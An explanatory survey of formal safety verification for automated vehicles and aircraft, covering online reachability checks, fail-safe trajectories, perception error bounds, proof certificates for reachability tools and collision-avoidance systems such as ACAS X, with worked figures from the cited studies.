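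Althoff and Dolan make the predicted areas smaller by assuming that other drivers do not reverse in their lane, enter a lane for oncoming traffic or exceed the speed limit by more than a chosen percentage. If the sensors detect that someone is breaking a traffic rule, the prediction drops that rule for that person. For example, once a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing, the prediction no longer confines them to pavements and crossings.

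A busy junction can have more than 100 road users, mostly pedestrians and cyclists. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, save computing time by starting with a rough prediction and refining it only when necessary. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s, will not exceed 14 m/s, and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². Their three types of model then give these areas for the car's centre after one second:

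| Model | Possible positions after one second |
|---|---|
| Limited speed, unlimited acceleration | within 14 m of where it is now |
| Limited acceleration | within 4 m of a point 10 m ahead |
| Follows its lane | 6 to 13 m ahead, anywhere across the lane |

Each area contains every position the other car could reach, so their intersection does too. If the ego vehicle stays out of the 14 m circle, the computer can skip the other two models. It can also reuse predictions from the previous cycle, because new measurements only narrow down what the other car could do.

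Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call a plan that passes such a check legally safe in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. The car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. It can still be hit, for example by a driver who runs into it from behind in a traffic jam, where it cannot escape. Pek and Althoff's check ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. An accepted plan may therefore include braking hard in front of someone who is following too closely.

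### The first road test

Althoff and Dolan published their road test in 2014. To their knowledge, it was the first non-trivial formal verification of an automated car during operation. They used a bicycle model, which treats the front wheels as one wheel and the rear wheels as another, and ignores the body's roll and pitch. Its seven variables are the car's two position coordinates, speed, heading, rate of turning, front-wheel angle and slip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it is going).

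This model is nonlinear, so the tool linearises it in every time step of 0.01 seconds and stores the reachable sets as zonotopes. It has to assume a bound on the linearisation error in advance. If the bound is too small, the tool rejects the plan instead of trying a larger bound. This can cause false alarms, but it keeps the computing time predictable.

The test car was a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. It performed a double lane change on a former steel production site in Pittsburgh, moving out as if to pass an obstacle and then returning to its lane. It did this 14 times on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac, and 13 times on a better surface. It always drove at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), because the researchers could not yet command its acceleration directly.

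The obstacle and the other traffic existed only in the computer, so that a failure could not cause a real crash. Althoff and Dolan analysed three scenarios, which differ in what a virtual car in the other lane does:

| Virtual car | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| 110 to 120 m away, stays in its lane | The ego vehicle can pass the obstacle |
| 85 to 95 m away, stays in its lane | The new plan fails, and the ego vehicle keeps its earlier plan to stop at the obstacle |
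| 110 to 120 m away, leaves its lane after 5.9 s | A new braking plan passes, and the ego vehicle stops before the other car could reach it |

Computing the reachable set of the ego vehicle took 4.2 seconds on a laptop, for a manoeuvre that lasted 7.5 seconds. Computing the occupancies of the other vehicles took only a few hundredths of a second. This was fast enough for a manoeuvre planned in advance, but not for an emergency such as a child stepping into the street, when the car needs a result within about 0.1 seconds. Althoff and Dolan planned to store checks of a few typical evasive manoeuvres in a database.

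The test showed that a computer could check a real car's manoeuvre faster than the car could drive it. It was weaker evidence that the bounds were right, because Althoff and Dolan based the set of starting states on recordings of the same test runs and left validating the disturbance bounds in extensive test drives to future work. They expected more variation at other sites and in other weather.

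### Braking or swerving at the last moment

Pek and Althoff cut the computing time to under 40 milliseconds and tested their method in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. Their method takes the first part of the planner's trajectory and adds a fallback plan, called a fail-safe trajectory. The planner can assume that other road users will do what is most likely, which makes the ride comfortable, because only the fallback has to be safe against everything they are allowed to do.

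Much of the method's speed comes from simplifying the problem, such as by planning forward and sideways motion separately with linear models. Pek and Althoff did not focus on errors in following the plan, which engineers could allow for by enlarging the obstacles by a safety margin or by computing the ego vehicle's reachable set, as Althoff and Dolan did. The 40 milliseconds and the earlier 4.2 seconds are therefore times for different calculations.

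The fallback starts as late as possible, so that it interferes with the planner as little as possible. How late that is depends on whether the car brakes or swerves. For a stationary obstacle, their formulas become

braking: v²/(2a) + vδ

swerving: v(√(2d/a) + δ)

where v is the speed, a the greatest acceleration in either direction, δ the reaction time of the brakes or steering, and d the sideways distance to the next lane. With a = 8 m/s², δ = 0.3 s and d = 3.5 m, the car needs these distances:

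| Speed | Braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 9.3 m | 12.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 31.0 m | 24.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 65.3 m | 37.1 m |

Above about 15 m/s, the car can wait longer before swerving than before braking, provided that the next lane is free. The states from which at least one of the two manoeuvres still works form an under-approximation of all the states from which the car can stay safe. An over-approximation would be dangerous because it could include states from which neither manoeuvre works.

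In one experiment, Pek and Althoff gave the BMW a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s before the fallback plan took over and stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in ahead of the BMW and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian whose crossing of the road was simulated. This swerve caused the highest sideways acceleration of all the experiments, 4.8 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. The checks in these three experiments took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds.

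The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments, but the situations were simple and the moving road users were simulated. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues instead used critical situations recorded in real urban traffic. The automated car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not account for other road users. This is strong evidence that safety does not depend on the planner. It doesn't show how drivers would respond to such a car, because the people in a recording cannot react to it.

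### How often would the check intervene?

A safety system that constantly brakes for no reason would be of little use, so Pek and Althoff tested how often theirs would intervene. They recorded four drives with the BMW on 13 March 2019, during the afternoon commute. Each drive followed a 17 km route from Unterschleißheim into Munich and took about 23 minutes. A person drove, and the researchers later ran the check on the recordings, treating the driver's current input as the plan.

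They give results for the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 6,056 succeeded and 101 failed. The failure rate of 1.6% corresponds to about 23 seconds of the drive. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
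| A pedestrian suddenly stepped into the lane | 3 | yes |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
| The optimisation software failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | no |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | no |

The 33 failures over right of way happened because the prediction included oncoming drivers turning across the car's path when they should have waited. Adding the missing rules would prevent these false alarms, but the car would then rely on other drivers to give way. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

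The 18 cases of high uncertainty may not all count as justified. The check correctly rejected plans it could not prove safe, but better sensors might have shown that there was no danger. Without these cases, only 29 of the 101 interventions responded to something a driver or pedestrian had done. The rate also comes from tests with a human driver, who sometimes followed too closely. An automated planner that kept its distance would avoid the interventions this caused, but not the false alarms.

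### Race cars with an unverified backup

A check can also monitor a controller directly, without requiring a plan that ends in a stop. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) did this with one-tenth-scale race cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. Twenty times a second, the computer calculates where the controller's current steering and speed commands could take the car within one second. If any of these possible positions overlap an obstacle, the edge of the track or another car's predicted path, a cautious backup controller takes over. The normal controller regains control after it has proposed safe actions for 1.5 seconds.

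The computer has 25 milliseconds for each check. It starts with a rough over-approximation made of boxes and repeats the calculation with half the step size while time remains. On the race car's small onboard computer, on average at most 0.03% of the checks missed the deadline.

Musau and colleagues counted collisions in simulated races lasting one minute. They tested three normal controllers at speeds of 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles on the track. Each controller drove 60 races without the backup and 60 with it:

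| Normal controller | Races with a collision, no backup | Races with a collision, with backup |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network using camera images | 41 | 12 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 | 10 |

The backup prevented most collisions overall, but the controller that steers towards gaps did worse with it. That controller collided ten times when the backup was in use, all at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of opponents, a setting in which it had no collisions without the backup.

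These collisions are consistent with the proofs behind online verification, because this design guarantees less. Musau and colleagues did not verify the backup controller, so it could still crash after taking over. They also predicted opponents' motion by assuming constant speed and direction, while a check for legal safety would account for possible turns and braking. In later experiments, predicting further ahead eliminated all collisions, but the backup controller then drove much more of the time.

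Greater uncertainty also makes the backup take over more often. Musau and colleagues varied the uncertainty in the parameters of the car's model. With exact parameters and a perfectly known position, the neural network was in control 80% of the time. With parameters uncertain by 45%, this fell to 38%. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, it fell to less than 2%.

### Emergency braking before the car is on the road

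Engineers can also use reachability analysis at the design stage to find out when an emergency braking system will fail. In *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017) analysed what happens when the first of two or three simulated cars in a line brakes. They had a simulator but no equations for the cars, so their tool, DryVR, uses a few dozen simulations to estimate how far apart runs that start from similar conditions can drift. Like other bounds estimated from data, this one gives only a statistical guarantee.

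Fan, Qi and Mitra considered two cars travelling at 30 m/s, with initial gaps of 40 to 50 m and reaction times of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. They divided these gaps and times into 170 combinations of small ranges. For each combination, the tool either proved that the cars stay at least 2 m apart or computed an upper bound on the speed of impact. In one of the worst combinations, with a gap of 40 to 41 m and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the bound was 17.5 m/s. They then weighted each bound by how often drivers have such gaps and reaction times, which gave an average of 2.86 m/s. Unlike a plain safety check, this average takes into account how severe a collision could be and how likely it is.

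Adding a third car makes the whole line less safe, so the cars need larger gaps. At 22 m/s, two cars that brake equally hard and have reaction times of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds need a gap of more than 44 m. With three cars, the first gap has to be more than 47 m and the second more than 49 m. Each scenario took 3 to 5 seconds to analyse on a laptop, which is too slow for an emergency on the road but fast enough to compare hundreds of designs.

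### A neural network in place of the calculation

In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (December 2025), Fan, He and colleagues proposed training a neural network to predict the reachable set directly. They generated a million training examples with NNV, an existing reachability tool. The network takes the ranges of the car's state and controls and outputs the ranges for the next step. Each step took about 0.1 seconds, compared with more than 10 seconds for NNV. They tested the network only in simulation.

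The network's safety result matched NNV's in all 100 random scenarios with one car and all 100 with two. With 100 matches out of 100, the network could still be wrong in up to 3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. Its predicted sets were also slightly too small. After five steps with one car, they covered on average 95% of the area of possible positions that NNV computed. The network's output is therefore not an over-approximation, so a car that passes the check could still collide.

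The hundredfold gain in speed is relative to NNV, which is slow for this task. Pek and Althoff's check covered the next five seconds in under 40 milliseconds without a neural network, although it used a simpler model of the car. A network that imitates a slow but accurate tool might still be useful for quickly discarding bad plans before a sound method checks the rest.

### Industrial use and evidence from the road

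BMW supported Pek and Althoff's driving experiments and provided a recorded urban scenario to Pek, Koschi and Althoff. The Technical University of Munich's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a joint project with Ford that aims to check trajectories while the car drives and provide fallback plans. None of these research projects reports using the method in cars on sale or in a robotaxi service. Pek and Althoff write that authorities would have to regulate the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers could certify the method for series production.

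None of these tests compares the crash rates of cars with and without online verification on public roads, so they provide no field evidence that it reduces crashes. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues conclude that the method could drastically reduce accidents, but they base this on recorded scenarios. The four drives to assess interventions in Munich traffic covered 68 km, with a person at the wheel. Measuring an effect on crashes would take far more driving. Pek, Koschi and Althoff cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 440 million km to show with 95% confidence that they perform better than human drivers, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night.

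## What does a safety proof leave unproved?

A successful check proves that no run of the model reaches an unsafe state. Applying that result to a car on the road requires assumptions that the calculation cannot test. Althoff and Dolan list four for their online check: the sensors must detect every relevant road user, the models must include everything the real vehicles might do, the bounds on uncertain quantities must hold, and other people must obey the traffic rules until the sensors detect a violation. The proof also depends on the software that computes it, and it does not show that the specification is the right one.

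### Missing a road user

If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the online check may accept a plan that would drive the vehicle into them. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, by Bansal, Kim and colleagues, reviews four fatal crashes involving automated vehicles. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash cushion in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, the system classified a pedestrian so inconsistently that it ignored them.

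Their remedy is to separate two tasks. Planning a route through traffic requires knowing what each object is and where it is heading, which takes neural networks. Avoiding a collision only requires knowing that something is there. For this second task they analyse Depth Clustering, an algorithm without a neural network that uses distances measured by lidar, a laser scanner. It distinguishes obstacles from drivable ground by how steeply the surface rises between neighbouring laser points. Since this is plain geometry, one can calculate which obstacles it is certain to detect. In simplified form, the condition is

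y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose a is 0.004 and b is 0.1 m. The algorithm then detects every obstacle at least 0.3 m high within 50 m. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from 21.6 m/s, which gives it a speed limit.

Bansal and colleagues found no obstacle that the algorithm had missed in recordings from Waymo's cars. This result involved some judgement, because an automated comparison had flagged possible misses, and they inspected these and attributed 153 of them to inaccurate labels.

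The guarantee does not cover every obstacle. The algorithm treats a surface that rises gently enough as ground, and the laser cannot detect a child behind a parked van. An engineer can assume that someone might step out of each hidden area, but the car must then slow down for every parked van. Detecting objects without classifying them also enlarges the areas they are predicted to reach, because the check cannot confine pedestrians to pavements and cars to their lanes without distinguishing between them.

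### Does the model include what the car really does?

Althoff and Dolan compared their model of the car with recordings of its lane changes. The position and heading matched closely, but the rate of turning and the front-wheel angle were slightly off because the model leaves out effects such as delays in the steering. They cover such differences by adding disturbances to the model. For example, they let the rate at which the slip angle changes vary by up to 0.2 radians per second, which works only if that limit is large enough to cover the model's real errors.

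Engineers can use reachset conformance testing to look for evidence that a model covers the real system's behaviour. They record a real manoeuvre, compute the model's reachable set for the same starting state and commands, and check whether every measurement lies in the set, allowing for measurement error. If a measurement lies outside, the model is wrong, and they widen its bounds until the set contains that measurement.

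For example, the braking car from the first section starts at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 to 8 m/s². According to the model, it covers between 16 and 17 m in the first second. If a test car covers 17.2 m, it must have braked at only about 5.6 m/s². The engineer lowers the model's minimum braking from 6 to 5.6 m/s², and the worst-case stopping distance rises from 33.3 to 35.7 m. The car still stops before an obstacle at 40 m, so the proof still holds.

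The test has to check distance and speed together. After one second, the model allows speeds of 12 to 14 m/s, so a measurement of 16.1 m and 13.9 m/s is within its ranges for both distance and speed. But according to the model, a car still moving at 13.9 m/s must have covered at least 16.9 m, so this measurement also refutes the model.

Althoff and Dolan describe a similar procedure but leave it to future work. Engineers would estimate the disturbance during test drives and widen its interval whenever an estimate falls outside it.

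A single measurement outside a model's reachable set shows that the model is wrong, but no number of measurements inside the set can prove it correct. If 300 test stops all stay inside, the chance that the next one falls outside could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Even this figure holds only if the next stop takes place under similar conditions, so tests on dry asphalt are no evidence about braking on wet leaves. A model can also pass these tests because it allows too much. One that allows any braking rate from 0 to 10 m/s² would agree with almost every recording, but it couldn't be used to prove that the car stops, because it includes the case where the car doesn't brake at all.

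### How often does a bound hold?

Sensor errors often have no strict limit. For position and heading, Althoff and Dolan used the noise specified by the manufacturer and set the bounds at three standard deviations, which is 6 cm for position. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one reading stays within such a bound with probability 0.997. Five independent readings all stay within their bounds with probability

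0.997⁵ ≈ 0.985,

and a hundred readings with a probability of only about 0.74. A reading outside its bound rarely leads to a crash, but the proof no longer covers that run.

Wider bounds solve this part of the problem. Althoff and Dolan give 99.999% as an example of the probability an engineer might require. If each of a hundred readings has that probability of staying within its bound, the probability that all of them do is 99.9%. For normally distributed errors, the bounds have to be 4.4 standard deviations wide instead of three, which increases the 6 cm to about 9 cm.

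The assumption of a normal distribution is harder to fix. Lin and colleagues point out that a tunnel can block GPS reception. The position error may then grow for as long as the car is inside, and a bound based on the sensor's ordinary noise would not cover that growth.

### Why cameras are harder

A requirement for a braking controller can refer to quantities such as speed and distance. The natural requirement for a neural network that reads camera images is that it report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. But the network's input is a long list of brightness values, and nobody has a formula for which lists show a pedestrian. If such a formula existed, the car could use it instead of the network.

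Reachability analysis would also require knowing which images the camera could produce in each state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, explain why this is difficult. Simple physical models of a sensor miss effects such as reflected lidar rays. Generative neural networks can imitate real images more closely, but analysing them together with the vehicle is still too demanding at realistic sizes, and the networks may not represent the real environment.

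Both groups therefore avoid modelling images. They treat the network's output as the true value plus an error:

y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the quantity to be estimated, such as the car's position in its lane, and v is the error. The analysis then needs only a bound on v.

Lin and colleagues use a worst-case bound. In their example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from images from a camera on the wing. They measured the network's errors on flight simulator images and chose bounds that cover a given share of them. They assume that errors within these bounds always push the aircraft towards the edge.

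The analysis proved the aircraft safe with bounds that cover 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the proof failed, because the worst errors within the bounds could steer the aircraft off the runway. The analysis also showed how to repair the controller. Changing how strongly it reacts to the two estimates made it safe at 99.7%.

These percentages are shares of images, not probabilities of a safe journey. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, the probability that all 20 images stayed within the 99.68% bounds would be about 94%. The risk of leaving the runway is probably much lower than 6%, because a single large error would seldom be enough to cause it.

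In a second example, a lunar rover navigates by camera in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive from each state before it needs light.

### Bounds from conformal prediction

Geng and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a bound from recorded errors without assuming a normal distribution. Suppose an engineer records 99 runs and notes the largest error in each. If a new run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. With a probability of at least 95%, it is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. For N recorded runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error with rank

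⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

A network's errors depend on where the vehicle is, so a single error bound for all states would be too wide in most of them. For a lidar-guided car, the errors are largest near corners. Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and compute a bound for each. The regions' failure probabilities must add up to no more than the permitted total of 5%. A reachability tool then treats the bounds as ordinary disturbances.

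They first tested this on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, guided by a network that estimates its position from blurred images. They compared their method with an existing one that sets a separate bound for each time step:

| | Seven regions | Best bounds by time step |
|---|---|---|
| Total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Test runs in which the errors stayed within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
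| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |

In the second test, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using lidar. With 95% confidence, it stays at least 21 cm from the walls for five seconds.

This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary safety proof in two ways. First, it allows one run in 20 to leave the computed sets, and these runs may not be spread evenly. If 3% of all runs take place in fog, the bounds could fail in every one of them without violating the guarantee. Second, the guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues had not trained the network on blurred images, but they could cover them because their recorded runs included the same blur. A different kind of blur would require new recordings, and so would a new controller, because it would take the car through different states.

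### When others break the rules

The online check assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules, and drops a rule for anyone seen to break it. Althoff and Dolan also build in some tolerance from the start, letting the virtual cars in their scenarios exceed the 7 m/s speed limit by 20%. The check can also drop a rule before it is broken. For example, if a parked car's reversing lights come on, the prediction allows it to reverse before it has moved. Dropping a rule never makes the proof unsound, because it only enlarges the area that the other vehicle might occupy.

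A car proved to be legally safe may still hit a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule if it detects the violation too late. At 10 m/s, a car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs more than 9 m to brake or swerve. If a pedestrian steps into the road 8 m ahead, away from any crossing, the car brakes but still hits them. The proof remains correct because it assumes that pedestrians follow the rules.

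To prevent this, the check could allow from the start for any pedestrian running into the road. A pedestrian standing 1.5 m from the car's path who can run at 3 m/s could reach it in half a second. To stop by then, braking at 8 m/s² after the same reaction time, the car would have to pass everyone standing at the kerb at no more than 1.6 m/s, which is walking pace.

### Errors in the calculation itself

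An over-approximation is only sound if the software computes it correctly. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so each operation may introduce a small rounding error. If a tool rounds the upper limit of a set downwards, the result can leave out states that the system can reach. Tools can avoid this by rounding outwards, but programming mistakes can still cause errors.

One solution is to check each result instead of verifying the whole tool. Modern SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, already produce proofs that a small, verified program can check. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, by Long Qian and André Platzer, applies this idea to tools that use Taylor models. The tool exports the Taylor model for each time step. The checker, written in the programming language Lean, then confirms three things:

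- integrating each Taylor model once more gives a result that lies inside it;
- the set at the end of each step lies inside the starting set of the next;
- all the sets satisfy the safety requirement.

Qian and Platzer extracted 17 results from three tools on benchmark problems. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected set may still contain every reachable state, because a rejection means only that the exported data do not prove that it does. But the rejections did lead Qian and Platzer to errors in both implementations. For the equation ẋ = x², Flow* reported a system as safe although its true solution exceeds the limit by about 0.00000005. The solver used in JuliaReach computed an upper bound that was too low by about 0.000002.

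For a car, a margin of a millimetre would cover errors this small. But an engineer must know the size of the error to choose such a margin, and a programming mistake that causes a tiny error in one problem may cause a larger one in another.

Checking the accepted results took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes, for systems with two to seven variables and no disturbances or jumps. This is practical at the design stage, but far too slow for a car that needs an answer within a fraction of a second. The user still has to trust Lean's compiler.

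Zonotopes, which Althoff and Dolan used in their road test, need a different kind of certificate. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, point out that nobody had formally verified any zonotope tool. They translate its results into proofs for KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The hard part is to prove that one zonotope lies inside another. Suppose the inner one has centre c and the outer one has centre b, and the matrices G and H contain their generators. It is enough to find a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

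HΓ = G, Hβ = b − c, and ‖(Γ, β)‖∞ ≤ 1.

The last condition means that the absolute values in each row of Γ and β add up to at most 1. For the intervals [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], G is 1, H is 2, and the solution is Γ = 0.5 and β = 0.

A fast solver might return 0.4999 instead of 0.5, which does not satisfy the first equation exactly. Hellwig and colleagues prove that an approximate solution is good enough if it stays far enough below the limit of 1 to make up for the error. The solver can therefore work quickly with rounded numbers, and the theorem prover only has to check its answer using exact fractions. They applied the method to a point mass and a jet engine, each with two state variables. In both cases they checked the final containment by looking at a plot, although their theorem would allow a formal proof.

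### The price of wide bounds

An engineer can make most of these assumptions safer by widening the bounds. The proof then covers more of what might happen, but the car becomes more timid. Suppose a car can see 40 m of clear road, reacts in half a second, and must always be able to stop within that distance. Its top speed depends on the weakest braking that the proof allows for:

| Weakest braking assumed | Highest speed allowed |
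|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 21.6 m/s (78 km/h) |
| 6 m/s² | 19.1 m/s (69 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 2 m/s² | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) |

Engineers call an analysis conservative if it rules out actions that would in fact be safe. Some of this conservatism comes from the method of calculation and adds no safety. Lin and colleagues compared their method with the set-based tool NNV for a neurally controlled rover near an obstacle. Both methods assumed the same errors, but NNV's set of states from which the rover might collide was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

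More computing time can reduce this kind of conservatism. When Geng and colleagues limited their tool to 25 separate sets per time step for the racing car, it had to merge many sets and could prove only that the car stayed at least 9 cm from the walls. With up to 100 sets, the proved distance rose to 21 cm, but the computing time rose from 49 to 109 hours. Allowing 500 sets did not increase the proved distance further.

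When the conservatism comes from the bounds themselves, narrowing them gives up some protection. If the results are too conservative, Althoff and Dolan suggest that engineers can use models that include real behaviour only up to a chosen probability. Better data can also help. For example, a car with a sensor that recognises wet roads can assume weak braking only when it needs to. Without such a sensor, a manufacturer that assumes braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 can let the car drive 11 km/h faster on the road in the table, but loses the guarantee whenever rain reduces the braking to less than 6.

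## Why are conflicts suited to this kind of check?

A missed pedestrian or a bound that is too narrow can undermine any safety proof, but there is little doubt about what a proof about collisions should rule out. Traffic engineers call the situations that lead to collisions traffic conflicts. In *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to a 1963 study that aimed to predict crashes. They cite the usual definition, in which road users come so close in space and time that "a collision is imminent if their movements remain unchanged".

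Engineers have checked for such conflicts at road junctions, between aircraft and in swarms of drones. Some researchers now also use the word "conflict" for clashes between road users' goals, including goals that represent values.

### A collision as a set of states

Vehicles follow fairly fixed paths through a junction, and vehicles from different roads can only collide where these paths cross. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2016), in *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, draw a conflict area around each crossing point, large enough to allow for the length of the vehicles. Their unsafe set contains every state in which two vehicles are in the same conflict area at once:

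B = { x : xⱼ ∈ (αᵢⱼ, βᵢⱼ) and xₖ ∈ (αᵢₖ, βᵢₖ), for some area i and two different vehicles j and k }.

Here xⱼ is the position of vehicle j along its path, and conflict area i extends from αᵢⱼ to βᵢⱼ on that path. Suppose an area covers 30 to 36 m on one car's path and 25 to 31 m on another's. The state (32, 27) is then in the unsafe set, but (32, 40) is not.

This definition refers only to positions, which sensors can measure and a model of motion can predict, so nobody needs to know what the drivers want or feel. The definition is a condition on the joint state of the two cars, since a position of 32 m is harmless for the first car unless the second is between 25 and 31 m.

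As with any safety property, a finite run is enough to show a violation, because once two cars have been in the same area at the same time, nothing that happens later can undo it. Vehicles could avoid conflicts by never crossing the junction, so Ahn and Del Vecchio give each one a minimum speed above zero.

People also agree that collisions are bad. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) write in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that aircraft collision avoidance became a favourite test case for verification because of its "very clear specification – absence of collision". Someone still has to choose how close is too close, and the choice depends on the purpose. Airliners keep miles apart, while a swarm of drones may have to fly in close formation to do its job. But once an authority has set a distance, anyone with the flight data can check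 whether two aircraft kept to it.

A collision is harmful enough to justify planning for the worst case. A car that brakes for a danger that never appears loses a few seconds, which is far better than a crash. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer make a similar case for aircraft. They argue that pilots and controllers resolve most conflicts early, so an emergency manoeuvre is a last resort. By then there is little time to work out what to do, so engineers should prove in advance that the manoeuvre is safe. The same caution would be harder to justify if the only harm were a slightly rough ride.

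A failed check can also give an engineer specific positions and speeds to replay in a simulator, to see whether the vehicles really collide.

The main difficulty is the number of vehicles. Ahn and Del Vecchio treat the junction as a workshop in which each conflict area is a machine that processes one vehicle at a time. They calculate the earliest and latest times each vehicle can reach each area. The vehicles can avoid a collision exactly when a timetable exists in which none of them is late. This works because the vehicles stay on their paths and move along them monotonically. The exact timetable is hard to compute for realistic vehicles, so they solve two simpler problems that bound the answer from either side. A supervisor uses the cautious bound to decide when to override the drivers. In simulations, the supervisor ran in real time at a junction whose layout was based on the 20 worst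 crash locations in Massachusetts.

### Manoeuvres that keep aircraft apart

In the 1990s, the aviation community was working towards Free Flight, under which pilots would choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds instead of following fixed airways. In *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry (1998) developed a way to prove that aircraft could then resolve conflicts safely. They surround each aircraft with a protected zone, a cylinder with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles, and define a conflict as an overlap between two zones. The unsafe set for the position of one aircraft relative to another is therefore a cylinder with a radius of 5 nautical miles.

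Air traffic controllers already use simple sequences of turns, climbs and speed changes, which pilots find easy to follow, so Tomlin and colleagues verify manoeuvres of this kind. In one of them, both aircraft do the following:

1. They cruise until they are a set distance apart.
2. They turn by the same angle and fly on until they have moved far enough sideways.
3. They return to their original heading until they are a second set distance apart.
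4. They turn the other way, fly back to their original paths and resume cruising.

Tomlin and colleagues model the manoeuvre as a hybrid automaton with the modes Cruise, Left, Straight and Right, and treat the other aircraft's uncertain speed as a disturbance. For each mode, they work backwards from the unsafe set, as in the two-aircraft game. In the worst case, the other aircraft flies as fast as it can when heading towards the first aircraft and as slowly as it can when heading away. The first aircraft should slow down if the other is ahead of it and speed up if the other is behind.

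One application of reachability analysis involves two aircraft flying at right angles to each other. Some starting positions that are unsafe if both aircraft keep cruising become safe with a 45-degree turn to the left, some with a turn to the right, and some with either. The remaining positions are unsafe whether the aircraft cruise or turn, so the aircraft must turn before they reach them. The calculation also shows how to choose the distances at which they turn.

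The unsafe set doesn't depend on fuel consumption or passenger comfort. As with a safety filter, these can influence the choice of controls only until the aircraft reaches the boundary of the unsafe set. This puts safety strictly above comfort, which is a value judgement, but one most passengers would accept.

### Unsafe advice from a collision avoidance system

As a last defence against collisions, all large passenger aircraft must carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has led the development of a successor, ACAS X. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, regulators in the US and Europe have acted to permit its use in commercial airspace.

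While TCAS follows fixed rules, ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of scores. A computer calculates this table in advance from the probabilities that aircraft will climb, descend or turn. The calculation minimises the chance of a near mid-air collision (within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically) and, with lower priority, the number of alerts that disturb the pilot.

Jeannin and colleagues verified ACAS X together with its developers. They derived a formula for the safe region of each advisory rather than propagating sets through time. The safe region contains the states in which following that advisory prevents a near collision. They proved the formulas correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera.

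For example, suppose two aircraft at the same height are flying straight towards each other, closing at 800 ft/s. One pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft takes 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 ft away by then, so the advice is only safe if the two start at least 4,950 ft apart. If the pilot flies level for three seconds before reacting, the starting distance must be at least 7,350 ft.

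Checking one entry in the table then takes only some arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. When they assumed a three-second delay, they found that at 97.7% of the points, either the advice was safe or no other advice would have been. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the formulas could not guarantee that the advice was safe, although a safe alternative existed.

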